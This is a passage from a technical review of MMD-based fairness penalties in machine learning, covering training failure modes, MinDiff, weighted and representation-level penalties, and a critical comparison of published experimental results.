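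Adjusting λ during training may not solve this, because λ can swing back and forth across the critical value. In a similar example, Ramirez and colleagues reach the constrained solution only when they damp the changes in λ. They also acknowledge that a model can meet a limit on its training data but exceed it on new data, and that a penalty may be better if fairness is one preference among several.

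### What can go wrong

#### The model shrinks its predictions

A model that gives everyone the same prediction has an MMD of zero. The prediction loss normally keeps a model from doing this, but the penalty can still make its predictions more alike.

Suppose the true outcome is again Y = U + A, which equals the score X, but the model may not use A. The predictor is Ŷ = wX, and the most accurate weight is w = 1. With λ = 10 and γ = 1, w = 0.15 optimises the penalised objective. The squared MMD falls from 0.177 to 0.021, but everyone keeps the same rank, so an employer who hires the top half of applicants would hire the same people as before.

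Stretching the predictions can also lower the MMD, because the scores then spread over many bandwidths. In this example, if training starts at w = 1, w settles at 1.08, so the penalty makes the gap in averages slightly larger.

Setting the bandwidth in proportion to the spread of the predictions fixes both problems, because rescaling then leaves the MMD unchanged.

#### The groups are too far apart

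With a Gaussian kernel, the part of the penalty's gradient that draws the groups together almost disappears when they are many bandwidths apart. In the example with a gap of 10 points, training that starts from the most accurate model stays close to it until λ exceeds about 500,000, even though a much fairer model has a better objective value once λ reaches 41.

Bińkowski and colleagues replace the Gaussian with the rational quadratic kernel,

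k(y,y′) = (1 + (y−y′)²/(2α))^(−α)

which falls off much more slowly. With α = 1, the squared MMD between two single-point distributions 10 apart has a gradient of 0.008. That is enough to train on, whereas the Gaussian kernel's gradient is practically zero.

#### A batch contains too few people from a small group

The unbiased estimator needs at least two people from each group. If a group makes up 1% of the data, 87% of random batches of 64 people contain fewer than two of its members.

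Rychener and colleagues solve this by adding people to the batch until it has at least two from each group. This overrepresents the small group in the prediction loss, so they give its members less weight there. If they had to extend a batch to N people, the two members of the small group together count as one person out of N − 1.

If the data are already sorted by group, it is simpler to draw a fixed number of examples from each group for the penalty and a separate random batch for the loss. The problem does not arise with simulated people.

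### MinDiff and penalties within true labels

The most direct use of MMD compares predictions across observed groups. *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (Prost, Qian and colleagues, 2019) introduced MinDiff, a method for classifiers that flag abusive comments or reject loan applications. A high score is bad for the person being classified, so MinDiff is meant to equalise false positive rates between groups. These are the share of harmless comments flagged or of good applicants rejected.

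The penalty is the squared MMD between the two groups' distributions of predicted probabilities, computed only for people whose true label is negative. If these distributions match, the groups' false positive rates are equal at every cut-off. An earlier version penalised the correlation between the prediction and the group, but zero correlation with a yes-or-no attribute guarantees only that the two groups' average predictions are equal.

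MinDiff needs the sensitive attribute for only some of the training data, and does not need it when the model is in use. Prost and colleagues also adapted it to a recommender system. They pair an item the user clicked with one the user did not, and penalise any dependence between the difference in scores and the difference in group.

*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) describes the same penalty computed only on people whose true label is positive, which targets false negatives. A large network can make such penalties useless by fitting the training data perfectly. It then gives every positive example in both groups a probability close to 1, so the penalty is almost zero, however large the gap between the groups is on new data. Computing the penalty on data held out from the prediction loss would reduce this problem.

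Equalized odds requires predictions to have the same distribution across groups within each true label, so training adds one penalty per label. Unlike demographic parity, it allows predictions to reflect a real difference in outcomes between groups. It also treats the recorded labels as correct, which is a weakness if past discrimination affected them.

MinDiff can also correct a model whose parameters are secret. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, prompt a commercial language model for the probability of each combination of label and group, given a person's description. They then train a small network on these probabilities with a MinDiff penalty, leaving the language model unchanged.

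### The weighted penalty of Makar and D'Amour

Separate penalties for each label divide a batch into small pieces. Makar and D'Amour show the consequences with a classifier that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. They deliberately removed most of the healthy women from their training data, so that a network could use a patient's sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The table shows each kind of patient's share of the data, together with a weight explained below:

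| | Pneumonia | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 27%, weight 0.38 | 7%, weight 3.4 |
| Men | 3%, weight 6.6 | 63%, weight 0.73 |

Training uses batches of 64 images. An average batch has 17 women and only 2 men with pneumonia, so the penalty for the pneumonia label is extremely noisy.

Their alternative is a single penalty on weighted data. A patient with diagnosis y and sex a gets the weight

P(Y=y) · P(A=a) / P(Y=y, A=a)

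In the weighted data, 30% of each sex has pneumonia, so diagnosis is independent of sex. The penalty is the squared MMD between the weighted women and the weighted men, and the prediction loss uses the same weights. By the formula for effective sample size in the previous section, an average batch now gives about as much precision as 9 equally weighted women and 17 equally weighted men. If the unweighted pneumonia rates differed even more between the sexes, a few very large weights could make this penalty unstable too.

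Makar and D'Amour assume that sex and pneumonia both affect the X-ray but that neither affects the other. In that case, the weights have the same effect as inverse probability weights with the diagnosis as the adjustment set. The weighted MMD therefore compares the model's outputs under do(sex = female) and do(sex = male), so it penalizes violations of interventional fairness without admissible attributes.

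A weighted MMD of zero does not guarantee equalized odds. A model could score women higher than men among the sick and lower among the healthy, so that the overall distributions match. But Makar and D'Amour prove that the most accurate predictor whose error does not depend on how sex and pneumonia are correlated has a weighted MMD of zero and satisfies equalized odds. The proof also assumes that everything pneumonia changes in an X-ray can be recovered from the image without knowing the patient's sex. They give electrocardiograms as a counterexample, because heart disease looks very different in children and adults.

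### Penalties on hidden representations

Makar and D'Amour apply their penalty to the network's hidden representation, the list of numbers it computes before the final prediction. According to Deka and Sutherland, this approach goes back to Louizos and colleagues, who in 2016 used MMD to make representations similar across groups in an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it.

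If two groups' representations have exactly the same distribution, anything computed from them also has the same distribution for both groups. Other people can then train their own models on the representation without reintroducing a gap between the groups. But requiring this match is stricter than necessary for a single predictor, because it also removes differences the predictor would have ignored.

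A small MMD is also harder to interpret when it is measured on a representation than on predictions. A network can divide its representation by 100 and multiply the next layer's weights by 100. Its predictions stay the same, but with a fixed kernel bandwidth the MMD falls almost to zero. The prediction loss does not penalize this rescaling, so either the representation needs a fixed scale or the bandwidth has to adapt to the representation's scale.

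*FnRGNN* (Park and Lim, 2025) penalises both representations and predictions. It trains a graph neural network to predict a number for each member of a network, such as a social media user, partly from that person's connections. The method gives less weight to connections between people from different groups. An MMD penalty then aligns the groups' hidden representations, while penalties on the Sinkhorn distance and on differences in mean and variance align their predictions. Park and Lim compute the penalties from 500 people sampled from each group. An automated search has to tune the weights of the two kinds of penalty together with a third setting for the connections.

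### Training against a two-sample test

Deka and Sutherland's method, MMD-B-Fair, replaces the size of the MMD with the power of a test to detect it. For a block test with b blocks of B people from each group, the power is approximately

Φ(√b · MMD²/√V − 1.64)

where V is the variance of the estimate from one block, and 1.64 corresponds to a false alarm rate of 5%. They use this formula without actually dividing the data into blocks.

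The network is trained to make the test for the sensitive attribute weak and a similar test for the outcome strong. It minimizes the first test's power minus the second's, plus an ordinary classification loss. The second test's power is included to rule out a constant representation, which would hide the outcome as well. The objective uses the tests' powers instead of their ratios MMD²/√V because, if the ratios were subtracted, the network could keep improving an outcome test that was already almost certain to succeed while leaving the sensitive attribute easy to detect.

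MMD-B-Fair also removes most of the incentive to shrink the representation. If the network divides the representation by 100, MMD² and √V fall by nearly the same factor, so the test's power hardly changes. But the gradient can still be close to zero if the groups start out so different that the test almost always detects the difference, because slightly reducing the difference then barely lowers the power.

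The basic version, which targets demographic parity, can take outcomes from one dataset and sensitive attributes from another, so no person's record needs to contain both. If the outcome and the attribute are strongly correlated, however, hiding the attribute also hides the outcome. Deka and Sutherland then run the sensitive-attribute test separately within each outcome, which targets equalized odds and requires both labels for the same people.

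The result also depends on the chosen b and B. If a test with one sample size fails to detect the sensitive attribute in a representation, someone with more data may still be able to detect it.

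## How well do MMD penalties work in experiments?

In most published experiments, an MMD penalty makes a model's predictions fairer and somewhat less accurate. Penalties for interventional fairness work best when researchers supply the correct causal graph. When an algorithm learns the graph from data, much of the benefit can disappear, and in some tests the penalised models were less fair than models trained without a penalty.

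### Artificial data

With artificial data, researchers choose the causal equations, so they can simulate an intervention and measure how a model's predictions change. Zuo and colleagues drew ten random graphs at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 30 variables) and generated 1,000 records from each graph, using linear equations with normally distributed noise. They chose a random variable as the sensitive attribute A and used the last variable in the causal order as the outcome.

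The experiments compared penalised models with three alternatives. Models that used every feature without a penalty, and models that left out only the sensitive attribute A, were accurate but unfair. Models that used only features A definitely does not affect were almost perfectly fair but much less accurate. The penalised models ranged between these extremes in fairness and accuracy. At some penalty weights, they were about as fair as the third alternative and about as accurate as the first two.

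The conditions were favourable, because Zuo and colleagues supplied the correct partially known graph and the direction of every edge needed to identify the effect of A. They then varied the conditions:

- With graphs learned from the data, for 10 and 20 variables, the trade-off between accuracy and fairness looked similar.
- Training on people simulated from the true equations, instead of from fitted distributions, made little difference. This is unsurprising for the linear data, because the fitted distributions had the correct form. A repeat with nonlinear equations, such as sines and hyperbolic tangents, is stronger evidence.
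- Holding one to three admissible attributes at their averages gave similar results.
- In four graphs with undirected edges at A, the penalty that averages over possible directions still offered a trade-off. Its models were not always worse than those trained with the true directions.

### School and credit records

The school data cover 395 pupils. Zuo and colleagues used sex as the sensitive attribute and the average of three test grades as the outcome. In their graph, sex affects only 4 of the other 28 variables, but a model without those 4 variables predicted grades less accurately. The penalised models again offered compromises between accuracy and fairness.

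The test set of 39 pupils is too small to measure unfairness well, as noted in the section on estimation. On the training data, unfairness approached zero under strong penalties. This shows that the optimisation works, but it is weak evidence about new pupils, because a penalised model should look fair on the data used to penalise it.

In the credit data, the model predicts whether a borrower will default, and the sensitive attribute is age. Zuo and colleagues compared borrowers aged 23 and 30, and measured unfairness as the difference between the two groups' average predictions. They report the same kind of trade-off. The test set contained a tenth of the 4,539 records, including about 113 borrowers aged 30. If a model predicted default for a fifth of each age group, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

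Both tests split the real records by sex or age, so they measure demographic parity. This matches interventional fairness here only if nothing causes sex or age. The tests cannot show whether the causal part of the method achieves anything that a penalty on the observed groups would not.

### Three methods compared

Chikahara compared the method of Zuo and colleagues, the method of Li and colleagues, and a new method that learns a graph over clusters of variables. The artificial data had 15, 30 or 45 variables in clusters of three, with 20 datasets of 5,000 records for each number of variables. One cluster of three yes-or-no variables was the sensitive attribute, which gave eight groups to compare. To make the data clearly unfair, Chikahara multiplied the direct effect of this cluster on the outcome by five.

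Here are the results for linear equations and 45 variables. Prediction error is the root mean squared error (RMSE), and unfairness is an MMD between predictions under interventions on the true equations. Judging by the formulas, Chikahara appears to report squared MMDs. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over the 20 datasets.

| Model | Prediction error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| All features, no penalty | 0.554 ± 0.210 | 0.081 ± 0.117 |
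| Sensitive attribute left out | 0.793 ± 0.120 | 0.046 ± 0.104 |
| Clusters definitely affected by A left out | 0.699 ± 0.135 | 0.033 ± 0.028 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 0.671 ± 0.044 | 0.040 ± 0.011 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.764 ± 0.049 | 0.052 ± 0.052 |
| Chikahara | 0.669 ± 0.171 | 0.020 ± 0.036 |
| Only features A truly does not affect | 1.069 ± 0.143 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

Chikahara's method has the lowest average unfairness of the methods that do not need the true graph, and about the same error as the method of Zuo and colleagues. For the unpenalised model, the standard deviation of the unfairness is larger than the average, so a few datasets with very high unfairness must account for much of the average, while most datasets show little unfairness.

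The bottom row shows how much accuracy is lost when feature selection is used to achieve perfect fairness. The errors are on a rescaled outcome, since most are smaller than 1, the standard deviation of the noise Chikahara added. If the rescaled outcome has a standard deviation of 1, predicting the average for everyone gives an error of about 1. The perfectly fair model therefore predicts nothing useful, whereas the two best penalised models explain about 55% of the variance.

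The nonlinear data are a weaker test of the penalties because there was little unfairness to remove. With 45 variables, the unpenalised models had an average unfairness of 0.021, and Zuo and colleagues' method gave 0.023. Even the unpenalised models had an error of 0.928, so they explained only about 14% of the variance.

With admissible attributes, Chikahara's method had the lowest unfairness on the linear data at every size. With 45 variables, its unfairness averaged 0.024 ± 0.026, compared with 0.039 ± 0.003 for Zuo and colleagues' method and 0.071 ± 0.054 without a penalty. Chikahara left Li and colleagues' method out of this comparison because its public code does not support admissible attributes.

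### Learned graphs and true graphs

Chikahara also ran each method with the correct partially known graph, the one that unlimited data would reveal. This separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of errors in the graph. The table gives the average unfairness on linear data. In the dense graphs, each variable has about four connections instead of two.

| Data | No penalty | Zuo, learned graph | Zuo, true graph | Chikahara, learned graph | Chikahara, true graph |
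|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 variables | 0.259 | 0.069 | 0.012 | 0.060 | 0.021 |
| 30 variables | 0.229 | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| 45 variables | 0.081 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 30 variables, dense | 0.099 | 0.124 | 0.015 | 0.040 | 0.006 |
| 45 variables, dense | 0.061 | 0.302 | 0.108 | 0.020 | 0.012 |

On the 15-variable data, Zuo and colleagues' method removes 95% of the unfairness with the true graph and 73% with a learned one. In the first three rows, the two methods are about equally fair when both have the true graph. Most of the unfairness that remains with learned graphs therefore comes from mistakes in the graph, and a better distance between distributions would not remove it.

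In the two dense rows, Zuo and colleagues' method with a learned graph did worse than no penalty. With 45 variables, its models were five times as unfair as the unpenalised ones and no more accurate (an error of 0.503 against 0.492). Chikahara attributes this to undirected edges connected to the sensitive attribute.

Supplying the true partially known graphs instead of the learned ones reduced the unfairness from 0.302 to 0.108, even though the true graphs can also contain undirected edges. This removed about 80% of the excess over the unpenalised models, and all of the excess with 30 variables. Errors in the learned graph therefore seem to have caused most of the harm, and undirected edges may explain the rest.

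A penalty based on the wrong causal graph can create unfairness. Suppose Z affects both A and a test score, X = Z + U, but A does not affect the score. As before, 80% of people with Z=1 have A=1, compared with 20% of people with Z=0. If the score is the outcome to predict, an accurate model returns X and ignores A, which is perfectly fair under an intervention on A. But the data fit equally well with a graph in which A affects Z. Under that graph, the observed score gap of 0.6 is an effect of A, so the penalty pushes the model towards Ŷ = X − 0.6A. Setting A then changes everyone's prediction by 0.6, and the true squared MMD, with γ = 1, rises from 0 to 0.053.

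It is unclear why Zuo and colleagues found learned graphs harmless in their tests. Graph size doesn't seem to explain it, since their graphs had 10 and 20 variables and Chikahara found a large difference with 15. Chikahara uses three sensitive variables at once and a mix of yes-or-no and continuous variables, which may make the graph harder to learn.

The averages also vary from one experiment to another. For a further test, Chikahara generated new linear data and grouped the variables into clusters whose arrows form a cycle. The method of Zuo and colleagues does not use clusters to learn its graph, yet its unfairness rose to 0.172, 0.097 and 0.091 for the three sizes. With 30 variables, the unpenalised models' unfairness fell from 0.229 to 0.100. This test is not an exact repeat, because the clusters determine which variables count as sensitive, but differences of a few hundredths between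 methods still deserve little weight.

### Results on real datasets

Chikahara used three public datasets. Adult contains 48,842 census records, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its sensitive attributes are sex and race. German Credit has 1,000 applicants, with sex and age as sensitive attributes. The Open University data cover 32,593 students, and the task is to predict who passes a course, with disability as the sensitive attribute.

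Accuracy here is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Each cell of the table shows the mean AUC and then the mean unfairness, with standard deviations, over 20 random seeds.

| Model | Adult | German Credit | Open University |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.874 ± 0.004; 0.030 ± 0.024 | 0.762 ± 0.060; 0.173 ± 0.011 | 0.697 ± 0.024; 0.061 ± 0.001 |
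| Sensitive attribute left out | 0.805 ± 0.049; 0.018 ± 0.014 | 0.695 ± 0.061; 0.101 ± 0.013 | 0.654 ± 0.019; 0.004 ± 0.000 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 0.812 ± 0.006; 0.015 ± 0.012 | 0.756 ± 0.008; 0.082 ± 0.000 | 0.641 ± 0.005; 0.005 ± 0.002 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.764 ± 0.002; 0.015 ± 0.008 | 0.750 ± 0.035; 0.151 ± 0.011 | 0.639 ± 0.011; 0.003 ± 0.001 |
| Chikahara | 0.829 ± 0.021; 0.014 ± 0.010 | 0.760 ± 0.061; 0.065 ± 0.008 | 0.660 ± 0.018; 0.001 ± 0.000 |

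On Adult, both MMD penalties halve the unfairness. If the scores are squared MMDs, halving them reduces a gap in average predictions by only about 29%, because the squared MMD grows with the square of a small shift. The most encouraging result is on German Credit, where Chikahara's penalty removes 62% of the unfairness and hardly changes the AUC. On the Open University data, leaving out disability removes most of the unfairness and does slightly better on both measures than the method of Zuo and colleagues.

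Many of the differences between methods are smaller than one standard deviation but may still be meaningful. The standard deviation measures how much a single run varies, which matters to someone who trains one model. The average of 20 independent runs is more precise, with a standard error less than a quarter as large. Chikahara's AUC on Adult is 0.017 higher than that of Zuo and colleagues, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors. The two methods differ in unfairness by 0.001, or about 0.3 standard errors, so these results don't show that either is fairer. All 20 runs use the same dataset, so neither the standard deviation nor the standard error measures how much the results would change with other people's records.

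The amount of tuning also differed. Chikahara tried 11 penalty weights for the new method and 6 for Zuo and colleagues' method, but used the public code's default weight for Li and colleagues' method.

### A test with a different measure

*A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, by Li and colleagues, tests the same MMD penalty but measures unfairness differently, as the RMSE between a model's predictions under do(A=0) and under do(A=1). Computing this RMSE requires pairing the predictions, presumably by person, so the measure would detect a model that reverses the ranking in one group while keeping the distributions equal.

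Zuo and colleagues' penalty reduced unfairness less by this measure. On artificial data with 10 variables and the lower of two noise levels, unfairness was 0.195 without a penalty, 0.150 when the model left out the sensitive attribute, and 0.137 with the MMD penalty. Li and colleagues' own method gave 0.119. The standard deviations range from 0.175 to 0.232, so these averages are all imprecise.

The benefit also seemed to depend on whether the sensitive attribute had causes. The table shows the average unfairness for different numbers of direct causes:

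| Direct causes of A | A left out | MMD penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.129 | 0.110 | 15% |

The penalty did best when nothing caused A, in which case comparing observed groups would have been enough. The standard deviations are again large (0.021 to 0.090), so this pattern is only suggestive.

Li and colleagues also used real records, but replaced the unknown causal process with one of their own. They learned a graph from each dataset, randomly chose a fully directed version of it to treat as the true graph, and fitted linear equations. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the MMD penalty reduced unfairness from 0.506 to 0.155. Li and colleagues' own method was less fair, at 0.171, but more accurate. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, with race as the sensitive attribute, the MMD penalty reduced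 unfairness from 0.273 ± 0.048 to 0.190 ± 0.120.

In these tests the penalised models were more accurate than the unpenalised ones. On Adult the error was 0.433 without a penalty, 0.413 with the MMD penalty and 0.375 with Li and colleagues' method. A penalty can improve accuracy on new data if it reduces overfitting, and overfitting is plausible because Li and colleagues split Adult into 100 batches of about 490 people. If overfitting explains the result, the comparison is little help in estimating how much accuracy a well-tuned model would lose by being made fairer.

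Methods rank differently depending on who tests them. On Adult, Li and colleagues found their method more accurate than that of Zuo and colleagues, while Chikahara found Li's method less accurate, with an AUC of 0.764 against 0.812. The two papers use different accuracy measures, sensitive attributes and causal models, so these results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, each paper reports that its own method does best overall, and a comparison by someone without a method of their own would be more convincing.

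### Penalties on observed groups

Researchers have used MMD to match observed groups since at least 2019, when Prost and colleagues designed the MinDiff penalty to equalise false positive rates. A more recent experiment by Makar and D'Amour shows that which groups are compared can matter more than whether MMD is used.

They used the pneumonia X-rays described in the section on training, drawn from 21,232 studies. In the training data, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. They compared four networks: one without an MMD penalty, one that matched the two sexes overall, one that matched them within each diagnosis, and one that matched them after weighting the data to make sex and diagnosis independent.

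They then built six test sets, across which the share of pneumonia patients who were women ranged from 10% to 95% and the share of healthy patients who were men changed with it. A network that uses sex to predict pneumonia should do well when the test set resembles the training data and badly when the link between sex and pneumonia is reversed.

The unpenalised network had the highest AUC on data like its training set, but its AUC fell rapidly on other data. Matching within each diagnosis reduced the decline. The weighted penalty lost some accuracy on data like the training set but did best on the test sets least like it. It also produced the smallest differences between the sexes in average prediction within each diagnosis, which is how Makar and D'Amour measured violations of equalized odds.

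In the training data, 79% of the women and 5% of the men had pneumonia, so a perfect diagnosis would violate demographic parity by about 75 percentage points. To satisfy a penalty that matched the sexes overall, the network still had to use sex, but in the opposite direction to its correlation with pneumonia. This network had a smaller demographic parity gap than the one with the weighted penalty, but its performance varied more across the test sets.

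The weighted penalty and the penalty within each diagnosis should in theory lead to similar models. To explain why the models differed in practice, Makar and D'Amour measured the MMD within each diagnosis on new images. It stayed close to its value on the training images for the network trained with the weighted penalty, but not for the other network, because each batch contained too few patients of some kinds for a reliable estimate. They suggest trying the weighted penalty if the MMD within each label differs a lot between training and validation data.

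Makar and D'Amour trained only 30 networks, one for each combination of settings they tried. Their error bars come from resampling the test images, so they do not show how much the results would change if the same network were trained again. Chikahara's real-data experiments do repeat the training, but on only one dataset.

Liu and colleagues report that their Cauchy–Schwarz penalty improves demographic parity and equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) on four tabular datasets and one image dataset, with competitive accuracy. They applied the Cauchy–Schwarz and MMD penalties to different parts of the network, so these results do not show that MMD is the worse distance.

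They also argue that their penalty is more robust to small changes in a trained model's parameters. Their evidence is a plot of the fairness loss around a trained model, where the innermost contour is smaller for their penalty than for KL or HSIC. This is doubtful evidence. If the innermost contour encloses the models with the lowest loss, a smaller contour means that a smaller change in the parameters moves the model outside it. The size of a contour also depends on which loss values one chooses to draw.

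### Problems with how unfairness is scored

Zuo and colleagues and Chikahara mostly score their models with MMD, the same kind of measure they use in training. A model can satisfy a measure without becoming fairer in ways that matter, and a score based on the same measure will not show this. If the bandwidth is too wide to detect a difference in spread, for example, both the penalty and the score will miss it.

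On real data, Chikahara's score is especially close to the new method's own training penalty. Both use the weighted MMD estimator, although the score takes its adjustment set from a published causal graph instead of a learned one. This gives the new method an advantage over the method of Zuo and colleagues, which trains on simulated people. Chikahara partly addresses the problem with a second check on the Adult dataset. The check simulates interventions and compares the probability of a positive prediction across the four combinations of sex and race, and the differences were small for the new method.

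Combining MMD with AUC also rewards models that merely shrink their predictions, a problem described in the section on training. If a model moves all its predicted probabilities 90% of the way towards 0.5, its AUC does not change, but its squared MMD falls by about 99% if the bandwidth is fixed and wide. Reporting the gap in selection rates between groups, with each model selecting the same share of people, would show that the model had not improved.

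The scores on real data also depend on causal graphs that nobody can verify. Zuo and colleagues assume that nothing causes sex or age, and they split the records. Chikahara takes graphs from earlier papers, some based on background knowledge and others on causal discovery algorithms. Li and colleagues invent a causal process that fits the data. If the assumed graph is wrong, a model can score well and still be unfair under a real intervention.

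None of the three papers on interventional fairness compares its method with an MMD penalty on the observed groups. This is the most important missing comparison, because such a penalty needs no causal graph and so is not affected by errors in learning one. It targets the wrong condition if the sensitive attribute has causes, but so does a causal penalty based on a badly learned graph. An experiment on artificial data could measure how accurate a learned graph must be for the causal penalty to give fairer predictions than the penalty on observed groups.
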